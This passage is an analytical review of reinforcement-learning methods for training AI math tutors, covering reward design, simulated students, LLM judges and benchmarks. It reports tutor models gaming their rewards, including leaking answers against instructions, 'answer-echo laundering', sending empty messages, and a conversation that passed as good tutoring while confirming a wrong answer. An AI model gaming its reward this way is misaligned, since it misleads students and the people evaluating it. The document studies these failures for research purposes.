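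These leakage rates depend heavily on the test. When Macina and colleagues later ran a TutorRL model in their own environment, it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from.

### Shortcuts that the judge lets through

With a low penalty, the tutors raised the student's score either by stating the solution outright or by leaving the student only a trivial calculation such as "2 + 3 = ?". For example, given an equation with an unknown in both the base and the exponent, the $\lambda = 0$ tutor worked through the possible cases in its first message and boxed the answer, despite an instruction in its prompt never to reveal one.

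A moderate penalty doesn't fully prevent the second shortcut. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a conversation with the $\lambda = 0.75$ tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone meant to square a number but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks for its value. The student says 81. The tutor replies that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student says 81 again, and the tutor congratulates the student.

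The tutor gave the answer away, and the answer is wrong. The original number was 81, so the squaring key would have shown 6,561. The conversation looks like good tutoring, with short messages, a question in nearly every turn and a student who keeps contributing. A judge that checks for those features without access to the correct answer could easily accept it. The student would probably repeat 81 on the re-test, and the tutor would then get no reward. But at $\lambda = 0.75$, an accepted conversation after which the student always fails still gets a higher reward than a rejected one after which the student succeeds less than 75% of the time.

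When the tutor is right, the re-test can't distinguish copying from understanding, because the student can still read the conversation. The penalty has to make up for this, which is why Macina and colleagues later tested the student on an unseen problem instead.

### Whether the tutor can still do mathematics

Training a model to withhold answers could make it worse at solving problems itself. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested for this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500, a set of harder problems.

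| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuned on accepted conversations | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 87.0% | 76.4% |
| TutorRL, hard version, λ = 1.0 | 86.1% | 73.6% |

Fine-tuning clearly lowered the model's reasoning scores, while reinforcement learning lowered them very little. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning better. But the DPO tutor also kept its scores, so a model can preserve its reasoning without learning from live conversations. The size of the updates may be part of the explanation, since the learning rate for fine-tuning was 40 times that for reinforcement learning and 100 times that for DPO. Fine-tuning at a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's reasoning, but it might also have taught the model less.

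The table includes only the hard version of TutorRL. On the problem-solving task of MathTutorBench, a benchmark for tutoring models, the original model scored 0.87 and the $\lambda = 0.75$ tutor 0.79, not far above the fine-tuned model's 0.77. The $\lambda = 1.25$ tutor scored 0.83. Some of this loss could come from tutors asking a question when the benchmark requires a number, which would be a side effect of training rather than lost knowledge. Either way, "no degradation" is too strong a claim for the tutor that the paper recommends as balanced.

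On the same benchmark, TutorRL did not make the model better at locating students' mistakes. The original model scored 0.39, the TutorRL models 0.35 to 0.36, and the fine-tuned model 0.45. The reward depends on whether the student succeeds, and this simulated student can often succeed without the tutor diagnosing its mistake.

### Adding up several objectives

TutorRL's reward depends only on whether the student succeeded and whether a judge accepted the conversation. A teacher would also care whether the tutor adapts to the student, checks understanding and stays encouraging. Developers usually score each quality separately and add the scores with fixed weights. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), for example, trains a Socratic tutor on three rewards weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its test has 30 items, and the main score varies by about 0.10 from run to run, so the test could detect only a large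 difference between weightings.

*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two rewards after every tutor turn. For the first, another model writes several correct student replies, and the reward is higher if the student model assigns a high probability to one of them. The second uses five levels of hint, from an open question to a full worked example of a similar problem. *UCO* finds the level at which the student is most likely to reply correctly, then rewards the tutor for giving one level less help.

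Wei and colleagues wanted to stop rewarding students who merely echo the tutor, but a tutor that states the answer also makes a correct reply more probable, and only the second reward discourages this. The first reward stays roughly between −1 and 1, while the second subtracts a fixed amount for every level by which the tutor misses the target. If that amount is 1, a tutor that is three levels off loses 3, which is more than the first reward can offset. The balance between UCO's goals therefore depends on how the two rewards are scaled. Wei and colleagues still report that UCO beats other models of its size on TutorRL's own test.

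GRPO has a further problem when several rewards are added together before it computes advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two rollouts. If one rollout earns 0 in total and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second rollout instead satisfies both goals and earns 2, the advantages are the same because GRPO rescales the group, so the model gets no extra credit for achieving both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case.

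They also found that weights often fail when one goal is much easier than another. The model picks up the easy reward first, even if the developer gave it a low weight. In tutoring, an encouraging tone is far easier to learn than a correct diagnosis. Their remedy is to pay the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

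In their mathematics experiments, this protected the more important goal better than a larger weight did. None of their experiments involved tutoring.

### PEARL's student and its judge

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for training Socratic tutors that normalises each of eight teaching criteria separately. The framework also replaces TutorRL's simulated student, which had no profile and was only asked to act like a student, with one that the developer can control.

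For each problem, a language model lists the pieces of knowledge the solution needs, and fixed rules link each piece to its prerequisites. The simulator records which pieces the student has mastered as a mastery state and updates it after each exchange. The algebra student from earlier, for example, might have mastered subtracting a number from both sides but not multiplying out a bracket. A separate profile sets how active, persistent, quick to understand, articulate and attentive the student is. At each turn, the simulator chooses an intention for the student, such as attempting the step or asking for help, then writes a message that fits it.

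This gives the tutor more varied practice. The student covered all 13 kinds of behaviour that Chang and colleagues looked for, including frustration and going off topic, while the students from MathDial and SocraticLM covered 11. Human experts who saw a real and a simulated reply in the same Eedi conversation identified the real one 61.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for MathDial's student. Guessing would give 50%. With 1,000 conversations, the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

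However, only 1.7% of the simulated student's messages showed a misconception, and about two thirds were correct attempts. The main weakness that Do and colleagues found in other simulators was that they corrected themselves as readily after "Try again" as after a hint that addressed their mistake. Chang and colleagues did not test whether their simulated student does the same.

PEARL has no re-test. A judge model reads the finished conversation, along with the correct solution and the student's mastery states, and scores it on criteria in three groups:

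- *Correctness of the instruction*: whether the tutor's statements are accurate, whether it avoids giving the answer away too early, and whether it completes the lesson.
- *Quality of the process*: whether it keeps explanations manageable, guides through questions, prompts the student to reflect, and adapts to the student.
- *Emotional support*: whether it is encouraging and treats mistakes as part of learning.

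Every score becomes zero if the lesson is incomplete. Completing it partly requires getting the student to the right answer, so the student's success counts, but only within the conversation. The leakage criterion is more flexible than TutorRL's ban because it can allow an explanation once the student has made several attempts and is still stuck.

The judge is a 32-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained on 803,000 examples graded by Gemini 3 Pro. When choosing the better conversation in each of 300 pairs, it agreed with experienced teachers 82.0% of the time, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.1. Agreement was 94.3% when the two conversations differed clearly in quality and 69.3% when they were close. The close cases matter most late in training, when all eight conversations in a group tend to be decent.

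### Turning eight scores into one update

If PEARL simply averaged its scores, the criterion whose scores varied most within a group would determine most of the update. Here are four invented conversations with scores on two criteria.

| Conversation | Leakage control | Adaptation | Advantage after averaging the scores | Average of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
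| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.21 | +1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |

Leakage control varies four times as much as adaptation, so after plain averaging it has four times the influence. The tutor learns to imitate A, which adapted poorly, and to avoid B, which adapted well. PEARL computes an advantage for each criterion $k$ and then averages:

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{\tilde r_k(\tau) - \text{mean}(\tilde r_k)}{\text{std}(\tilde r_k)}$$

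Here $\tau$ is a conversation and $\tilde r_k$ its processed score on criterion $k$. Both criteria now count equally.

A teacher wouldn't always want equal influence. The separate method treats A and B alike, even though only B gave the answer away. If good adaptation should never excuse a fault, a gate like the one PEARL uses for incomplete lessons makes more sense than an average.

Normalising each criterion separately also magnifies noise. If eight conversations score between 0.70 and 0.72 for emotional support, dividing by the small standard deviation makes the advantages as large as if the scores were widely spread. PEARL therefore first rounds each score to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All eight scores become 0.7, so emotional support has no effect on the update.

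Long conversations lose a little of the rounded score. For a conversation with $N$ turns, where the shortest completed one in its group has $N_{\min}$, the score becomes

$$\tilde r_k = \ell_k + (r_k' - \ell_k)\,0.98^{\,N - N_{\min}}$$

where $r_k'$ is the rounded score and $\ell_k$ the bottom of its band. A score of 0.7 belongs to the band that starts at 0.6, so ten extra turns reduce it to 0.68. However long the conversation runs, it can't fall below 0.6, and a better lesson always outranks a shorter but worse one on that criterion.

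This small penalty cut the average conversation from 15.0 rounds to 6.9, probably because of the normalisation. When all eight conversations have the same rounded score, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference as large as a difference in scores would be. This can happen on all eight criteria at once.

### What PEARL achieved

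Chang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 193,000 examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was the tutor. They then added the other parts one at a time and had PEARL's own judge score the results out of 100.

| Version | Leakage control | Reflection | Average of eight | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 75.9 | 57.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
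| + separate advantages | 84.7 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| + rounding | 84.7 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| + turn penalty | 89.3 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

In the second row, one objective dominated training. Reinforcement learning raised the score for prompting reflection by 33 points, while leakage control declined. Using separate advantages raised leakage control by more than 10 points without lowering the reflection score. The turn penalty lowered the score for guiding through questions from 93.3 to 88.6, a drop that isn't visible in the average.

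PEARL's judge also supplied the training reward, so the tutor's scores need checking with a different judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the finished tutor an average of 84.2, up from 69.1 for the original model. Leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5 and reflection from 37.0 to 82.6, so most of the improvement is not specific to one judge. But the tutor scores above GPT-5.1 with PEARL's judge (92.9 to 91.8) and below it with Gemini (84.2 to 85.7), so it may have learned some habits that PEARL's judge scores especially highly. Gemini isn't fully independent of PEARL's judge, because an earlier Gemini model graded that judge's training examples.

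The strongest evidence comes from experienced teachers, who compared complete conversations without knowing which model had produced them. With ties counted as half a win, PEARL won 66.5% of comparisons against its original model and about 80% against two other tutoring models. Teachers preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL, which won 42.9% of comparisons against GPT-5.1 and 41.2% against Gemini 3 Flash. Those two models were only prompted to teach Socratically and had not gone through PEARL's training.

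The teachers read conversations with a simulated student. No real student talked to PEARL's or TutorRL's tutor, so neither study measured learning gains in people. They also don't show whether a higher $\lambda$ would help people or only frustrate them, or whether the reflection that PEARL's tutor so often prompts improves understanding. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a later test of transfer, which their simulated student didn't take.

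## Rewarding what the student can do on a new problem

TutorRL needs a penalty for giving away the solution because its student can still see the tutor's words when retaking the tutored problem. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues argue for changing the test instead. Their training method, EDUARDO, gives the student a new problem and hides everything the tutor wrote. But a tutor trained on this test alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations.

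Much of the set-up follows TutorRL. A frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct again plays the student, and the tutor doesn't see the correct answer. The tutors are four Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, which generate hidden reasoning before each reply. Each training step uses 16 problems, with 16 conversations on each, and the update uses DPPO, a variant of GRPO that is more stable over long conversations. A run of 100 steps takes 10 to 12 hours on eight GPUs, plus more GPUs for the student and the judge.

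### Hiding the tutor's words

After a conversation about 3(x + 4) = 18, the student might attempt 5(x − 2) = 20. Remembering that x was 2 doesn't help, because x is now 6.

Before this post-test, the training program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's. If the tutor wrote "The equation becomes 3x + 12 = 18, so x = 2" and the student replied "ok, x = 2", the student starts the test with nothing useful. If the tutor instead asked what the 3 multiplies and the student wrote "both terms, so 3x + 12", the student can still read that line during the test. So the tutor can raise the score only by getting the student to write something reusable.

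Hiding the tutor's words is a crude application of ICAP, which Macina and colleagues draw on here. ICAP ranks passive learning lowest but not at zero, and a person who silently follows a good explanation may well remember it. The test also gives full credit for a line the student merely copied from the tutor. During development, some tutors exploited this by telling the student the answer and asking for it back, which the researchers call answer-echo laundering. Another exploit was to send messages with no content and be rewarded for whatever the student worked out unaided.

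### Two gates

EDUARDO adds two pass-or-fail checks, or gates. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the conversation as the student saw it, along with the correct answer. It votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides.

The leakage gate fails a conversation if the tutor does any of the following:

- states the final answer before the student has written it
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything
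- lays out the whole solution, so that the student only has to do arithmetic or repeat it

Phrasing a hint as a question doesn't make it acceptable. For example, "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x. To reject a conversation, the judge has to quote the message at fault.

The tutor may name a method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example. Research on human tutoring gives this timing some support. VanLehn and colleagues (2003), cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), found that explanations worked best after the student had gotten stuck. The tutor's instructions are looser, because they count even a guess as an attempt, and a student who has guessed once isn't necessarily stuck.

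The correctness gate fails a tutor that makes a mathematical error, rejects a correct step or confirms a wrong one. It also fails a tutor that never addresses a student's mistake, has the student recite supplied words, or never engages with the problem. The recitation rule targets answer-echo laundering, and the engagement rule targets empty messages. The rule about mistakes gives the tutor a reason to notice them, which TutorRL's reward hardly did. A judge with this rule and the correct answer should also have caught the TutorRL conversation in which tutor and student agreed on 81 when the answer was 6,561.

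### Normalized gain

The student attempts each new problem 16 times without any conversation, which gives a success rate $p_{\text{pre}}$. After the tutoring, the student attempts it another 16 times with only its own messages in view, which gives $p_{\text{post}}$. The *normalized gain* is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

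If the student gets 4 of 16 right before and 7 of 16 after, the gain is (0.4375 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.25, or a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. With only 16 attempts, a rise from 4 to 7 could easily be luck, so training relies on averaging over many conversations.

The measure comes from physics teaching. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class whose average rose from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19 points out of a possible 56, or a normalized gain of 0.34. Hake wanted to compare courses whose students started at different levels, and a class that starts at 90% has little room to improve.

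However, the adjustment favours groups with high pre-test scores. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) found this bias in normalized gain using test scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses. In EDUARDO, one extra correct answer raises the normalized gain by 1/12 for a student who starts at 4 of 16, but by 1/4 for a student who starts at 12 of 16. This affects averages over many problems more than it affects training. The 16 conversations in a group share the same problem and pre-test, so the adjustment can't change which of them helped the student most.

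Falls in the score need separate treatment. A student who drops from 15 of 16 to 12 of 16 would get a normalized gain of −3, which could swamp everything else. EDUARDO therefore uses the plain difference for falls, about −0.19 in this case. The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{if both gates pass and the score doesn't rise} \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

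where $\gamma$ is a discount for length. It equals 1 as long as each of the tutor's turns stays within 150 visible tokens and 512 thinking tokens. If every visible message is twice that length, $\gamma$ falls to one half. Because $\gamma$ multiplies only positive gains, a tutor can't earn anything just by being brief.

A tutor that states the solution gets a reward of −0.2 even if the student then solves the new problem every time. The "hard" version of TutorRL had the same structure, but its test still favoured stating the solution. Macina and colleagues expected this to give no advantage on a new problem, and they used the same −0.2 for every model size.

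Oddly, an honest tutor who confuses a student can score lower than one who hands over the solution and takes the fixed penalty. If the student's success rate falls from 8 of 16 to 4 of 16, for example, the honest tutor gets −0.25, which is worse than that penalty.

### The 8,671 problem pairs

The test needs a second version of every problem. Macina and colleagues started from TutorRL's 10,000 training and 500 test problems and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each with new numbers, a new story or both, while keeping the method of solution. They then checked the results in three ways:

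1. Gemini solved its own variant in a fresh conversation, without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, it tried again, up to three times.
2. The student model attempted the original and the variant 16 times each. The researchers rejected variants that the student solved more than 75% of the time, since these left too little room for improvement.
3. They also rejected variants whose success rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points.

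Nearly 99% of the problems got an acceptable variant. After the researchers removed pairs that the student never solved or nearly always solved, 8,238 training pairs and 433 test pairs remained. The student solves 28.9% of the original training problems and 28.0% of their variants, so the rewriting didn't make them easier or harder overall. Solve rates match less closely for individual problems and their variants, with a correlation of about 0.65.

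None of these checks directly confirms that the two problems need the same method. A variant could have a correct answer and a similar success rate but need a different method. The printed examples suggest that variants may more often be too similar to the originals. For example, one original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant is to find the same sum for 34,034. The first number is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and the second is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so a student who has factored the first only has to replace the 5 with a 2.

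Another pair is a better test. The student is told that $m$ is a root of $x^2 - 2x - 7 = 0$ and has to find $m^2 - 2m + 1$. The quick way is to substitute 7 for the whole expression $m^2 - 2m$, which gives 8. The variant says that $r$ is a root of $x^2 - 5x - 4 = 0$ and asks for $r^2 - 5r + 10$. Remembering the answer 8 doesn't help here, but the same method does, since substituting 4 for $r^2 - 5r$ gives 14.

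### What happened without each condition

To find out what each condition contributes, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor once with all the conditions and three more times, leaving out one condition each time. The last two columns give the share of 500 replies that Ped-RM, the learned scorer of teaching quality, rated above the human teacher's reply at the same point, halfway through a MathDial or Eedi conversation.

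| Version | Gain on new problem | Leakage | Wins over teachers, MathDial | Wins over teachers, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Without near transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

Removing the gates doubled the leakage but barely changed the learning gain. The gains of 0.25 and 0.23 each have a margin of error of about 0.04, so they are indistinguishable. Rewarding learning gain therefore did not stop the tutor from giving away answers, even when the gain was measured on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

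Training only compares conversations within a group, so if telling and teaching lead to the same score, neither gets an advantage and the model keeps whatever habits it started with. Macina and colleagues write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Only the gates discourage telling, since the new test just removes the incentive for it.

The test affects whether the tutor tells the student the answer, although the researchers conclude that the gates determine this and the test shapes only how the tutor teaches. The version without near transfer kept the gates, but its tutor still leaked the answer in 47% of conversations, 17 points more than with the full method. In that version, the student retook the tutored problem with the tutor's words hidden, so the tutor could again earn reward by getting the answer into one of the student's messages. This result supports the researchers'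 broader argument, because the same penalty worked better when the test did not reward leaking.

The 13% leakage in the third row isn't a sign of good teaching, because 27% of the tutor's messages in that version reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything. These messages were empty because the model used up its tokens thinking. In addition, 40% of conversations hit the length limit before finishing.

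The full method still leaked in 31% of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro measured this, while Qwen3.6-27B enforced the gates in training, so some of the 31% may be cases where the two judges disagree. The rest would be leaks that the penalty didn't eliminate. The win rates should also be read with caution because no person compared the replies. On Eedi, where real students wrote the messages, the version without gates won slightly more often than the full method.

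EDUARDO's experiment doesn't include a tutor trained with the gates but no reward for learning gain, so it can't show how much of the good teaching came from rewarding the student's improvement and how much from the judge's rules. In TutorRL, removing the reward for the student's success from the hard version reduced both leakage and learning. This comparison matters more for EDUARDO because its learning gain varies so little between versions.

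A penalty for telling can also backfire. *Beyond Direct Answering* compared its Socratic tutor with and without a penalty for directness. The tutor leaked on 7 of 30 questions with the penalty and 4 of 30 without it. A difference of three questions is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure leakage after adding such a penalty rather than assume it has fallen.

The improvement over the untrained model depends on the starting model. Qwen3.5-4B beat the teachers on MathDial 30% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. But before training, 70% of its messages in full conversations were empty, so part of what it learned was to stop thinking and write a message. The 27-billion-parameter model is the fairer comparison because it had almost no empty messages. Its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29 and its win rate on MathDial rose from 82% to 89%, but its win rate on Eedi fell from 84% to 82%.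 Leakage stayed at 9%.

### Why good and bad tutors get similar gains

Learning gains with this simulated student differ surprisingly little between tutors. If learning gain is the goal of tutoring, a better tutor should produce more of it.

| Tutor | Gain on new problem | Gain on tutored problem | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 0.19 | 0.20 | 98% |
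| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 0.41 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 0.46 | 7% |
| EDUARDO-4B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 9% |

Qwen3-14B gave away the solution almost every time, yet its student did nearly as well on new problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro's student. A developer who ranked tutors by learning gain alone would consider the two models roughly equal.

Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts. The student takes the pre-test without any conversation, but by the post-test it has worked on a similar problem and can reread what it wrote. That alone could improve its answers. A fairer measure would subtract what the student gains when the tutor only writes "Go on".

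In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) compared retrying a problem with and without feedback. They had 13 open models play both teacher and student on four sets of hard problems. The student tried each problem up to ten times, with feedback after each wrong attempt. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 36.9 percentage points with feedback from the best available teacher and by 20.7 points when the student retried without feedback.

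Cupiał and colleagues also found that the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gain, and the choice of teacher only 1% to 12%. This split has limited relevance to EDUARDO, because EDUARDO always uses the same student, and for any given student the best and worst teachers could differ substantially. The students in the study also kept retrying the same problem with the feedback in view. The comparison with unaided retries is therefore more useful, because it shows how easily a developer could credit a tutor with improvement that the student would have made anyway.

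The choice of simulated student also affects the reward. In Do and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B often corrected itself after being told only "Try again", so training with it can't strongly reward a tutor for a good diagnosis. Macina and colleagues report that this student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it constructs the answer or copies it.

The gain on the tutored problem separates these tutors better. With the tutor's words hidden, students of the two tutors that usually told them the solution gained 0.20 and 0.22, while students of Gemini and EDUARDO-27B gained at least 0.41. Students who heard the solution apparently wrote less of it down. But this measure barely distinguished the four versions in the ablation, which all scored between 0.37 and 0.40 even though their leakage differed. The researchers sensibly treat simulated gain as a sign that training improved the objective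 it optimized, and rely on outside benchmarks to compare tutors.

The reward can still be useful for training when the average difference between tutors is small. The update depends on differences between conversations within a group, and one conversation may help with a particular problem much more than another. But a small average difference means the gates may be supplying a large part of the signal.

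### How the teaching changed

To see which habits training had changed, Macina and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model, before and after training, take over as tutor at 100 points in real tutoring sessions, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the tutor's moves into 13 types. The types come from the TutorMoments benchmark, which Zhang, Ross and colleagues built from the same sessions for their paper *When Help is Unhelpful*.

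| Move | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or working through the problem together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Encouraging, checking in or confirming an answer | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The share of independent work, in which the tutor steps back and lets the student get on with it, fell to zero.

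The tutor explains less and supplies fewer answers as a direct result of the leakage gate. The reward has no term for asking for justification, but the tutor probably does this more because its own messages, including any explanations, are hidden from the student during the test. When the tutor asks why a step works, the student writes the reason in its own message, which stays visible.

In one session, the student had to decide which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's added 2 each time, and Tom's doubled. The untrained model confirmed the answer and explained the difference itself, and the student said "Okay." EDUARDO-27B asked for the key difference. The student answered that Katie's was arithmetic because it added 2 each time, while Tom's was geometric because it multiplied by 2. If a test on a similar problem had followed, only EDUARDO-27B's student would have had anything useful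 to reread.

Macina and colleagues describe this as a discovery by the model. The reward probably encouraged it, but the model was also trained with instructions to deepen the understanding of students who could already solve the problem. The same instructions included the claim that students remember best what they "choose, work out, and put into their own words". A model given these instructions before every conversation will presumably ask for reasons fairly often, and reinforcement learning can then build on that. Counting the moves in a version trained with the same instructions but without hidden text would help to separate the two influences.

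Guiding questions increased the most, which is less clearly an improvement because Zhang and colleagues define this type to include questions that funnel the student towards a particular answer. In another session, the student had just said that the second term was 6 and that the rule was to multiply by three. EDUARDO-27B then asked what to do with the 6 to find the third term. The student answered "eighteen", but had little left to work out. The leakage gate should reject such questions when they leave only trivial work, but a judge has to decide what counts as trivial.

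Human tutors don't provide an obvious target for any of these shares. In the TutorMoments sessions, 17.7% of the tutors' moves were explanations and 10.2% were guiding questions. But Zhang and colleagues had instructed teachers to flag moments of ineffective tutoring, so these figures partly describe mistakes and missed opportunities.

The loss of independent work is a fault in the method. Each training conversation covers a single problem, and the test follows immediately. If the tutor has the student solve another problem alone, this takes up turns and reveals the student's progress too late for the tutor to use. The reward therefore never covers the stage at which gradually withdrawing support would help the student. A developer could extend each conversation over several problems and give more credit for solving the later ones with less help, but this would make training slower and the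 reward noisier.

Encouragement stayed rare because the simulated student is a frozen language model. It doesn't lose motivation without praise, so encouraging it can't improve its score. PEARL handled this by scoring emotional support directly. EDUARDO doesn't, which the researchers acknowledge is a gap. A discouraged twelve-year-old could quit the conversation if the tutor offers no encouragement.

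### One student, one subject, one run

Every EDUARDO tutor was trained with the same simulated student, an 8-billion-parameter model that makes a language model's mistakes. Macina and colleagues warn that the tutors may have adapted to that model's weaknesses, and they recommend training with a variety of students. The student is also unusually cooperative. It is told to collaborate with the teacher and that it will take a test at the end. A tutor that relies on students explaining their reasoning may get little from a real student who answers "idk".

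The post-test is more like an open-notes exam than a test of memory, because the simulated student can reread everything it wrote moments earlier. A person has to remember the idea, perhaps weeks later and without notes. Solving the new problem is better evidence of learning than repeating the old answer, but it doesn't measure retention over time.

All the training problems are in mathematics, where a program can change the numbers and check the new answer exactly. In history or essay writing, it is harder to define an equivalent new problem, and a judge would probably have to grade the post-test as well, which would bring back the errors that exact checking avoids.

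The ablation has the weakest support because it covers only one model size and one training run per version. Macina and colleagues say that it identifies which behaviour each condition affects but doesn't prove that each is necessary. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs. Such variation may explain why TutorRL's leakage rose by 8 points between two neighbouring penalties when it should have fallen. The jump from 31% to 61% without the gates is probably too large for variation of that size to explain. Smaller differences, such as 72% against 74% on Eedi, could easily reverse if the models were retrained.

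## How tutoring benchmarks grade teaching

EDUARDO's simulated student gained nearly as much from some tutors that gave away the solution as from tutors that rarely did, so Macina and colleagues relied on outside benchmarks to compare the tutors. A tutoring benchmark is a fixed set of teaching situations with a method for scoring what the tutor does in them. Developers can run one quickly without recruiting students, but the score depends on how much of the conversation the tutor sees, how many turns it gets, and who or what scores it. Adak and colleagues warn that a human rubric, an LLM judge and a simulated student's next answer are not interchangeable evidence.

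### Comparing one reply with a teacher's

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, divided mathematics tutoring into seven tasks:

- solving a word problem
- turning each step of a correct solution into a question for the student
- judging whether a student's solution is correct
- finding the first mistaken step
- reaching the right answer when the conversation contains a student's wrong one
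- writing the tutor's next reply, given only a short instruction to respond as an experienced and caring teacher
- writing that reply with detailed instructions to nudge the student, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them

A program can score the first five tasks against reference answers. The replies are harder to score because there is no single best thing to say. One option is to train a separate classifier for each quality of a good reply and add up the results:

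$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i(y)$$

Here $C_i(y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ has quality $i$ and 0 otherwise. MRBench, a small dataset by Maurya and colleagues, has suitable labels for eight criteria, including whether the reply offers guidance, whether the student can act on it, and whether it reveals the answer. But training a reliable classifier for each criterion would take far more labelled replies.

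Macina and colleagues instead trained Ped-RM, a small reward model that gives each reply a single score. It learned by comparing effective replies, which guide the student with questions and hints, with less effective ones, which tend to give away the answer. The benchmark's win rate is the share of conversations in which Ped-RM scores the model's reply above the one a human teacher wrote at the same point.

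The conversations come from MathDial and from Bridge, a collection of 700 snippets of real online tutoring by novice teachers. An expert teacher rewrote each novice's reply, and the researchers used held-out pairs of replies to check Ped-RM. It usually scored the expert's version above the novice's, but nobody tested whether students learn more from the rewritten replies.

### Better solvers are not better teachers

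The benchmark's first results cover eight models, six of which appear here. All of them are now old, but the pattern is still useful.

| Model | Solves problems | Finds first mistake | Win rate, short instruction | Win rate, detailed instructions | Win rate, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
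| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| SocraticLM (7B) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The last column uses the short instruction.

Across all eight models, skill at solving problems and skill at teaching look unrelated, although Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. The correlation between problem solving and the win rate when models are given the short instruction is about −0.06. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, fits the trade-off because it almost never beats the teacher. But LearnLM 1.5 Pro, the best solver, ties for the highest win rate with that instruction. Between the small and large Llama models, problem solving rises by 31 points while the win rate stays the same.

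A model can also solve a problem alone but fail on it when the conversation contains a student's wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of the problems alone, but only 19% when a student's wrong answer was present, compared with 84% for GPT-4o in the same setting. Some of these failures may be because Llama kept acting as a tutor when the task was to give an answer.

GPT-4o did worse at judging students' work, with an F1 of 0.67. A model that called every solution wrong would get the same score, because half of the solutions contained a mistake and its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1.

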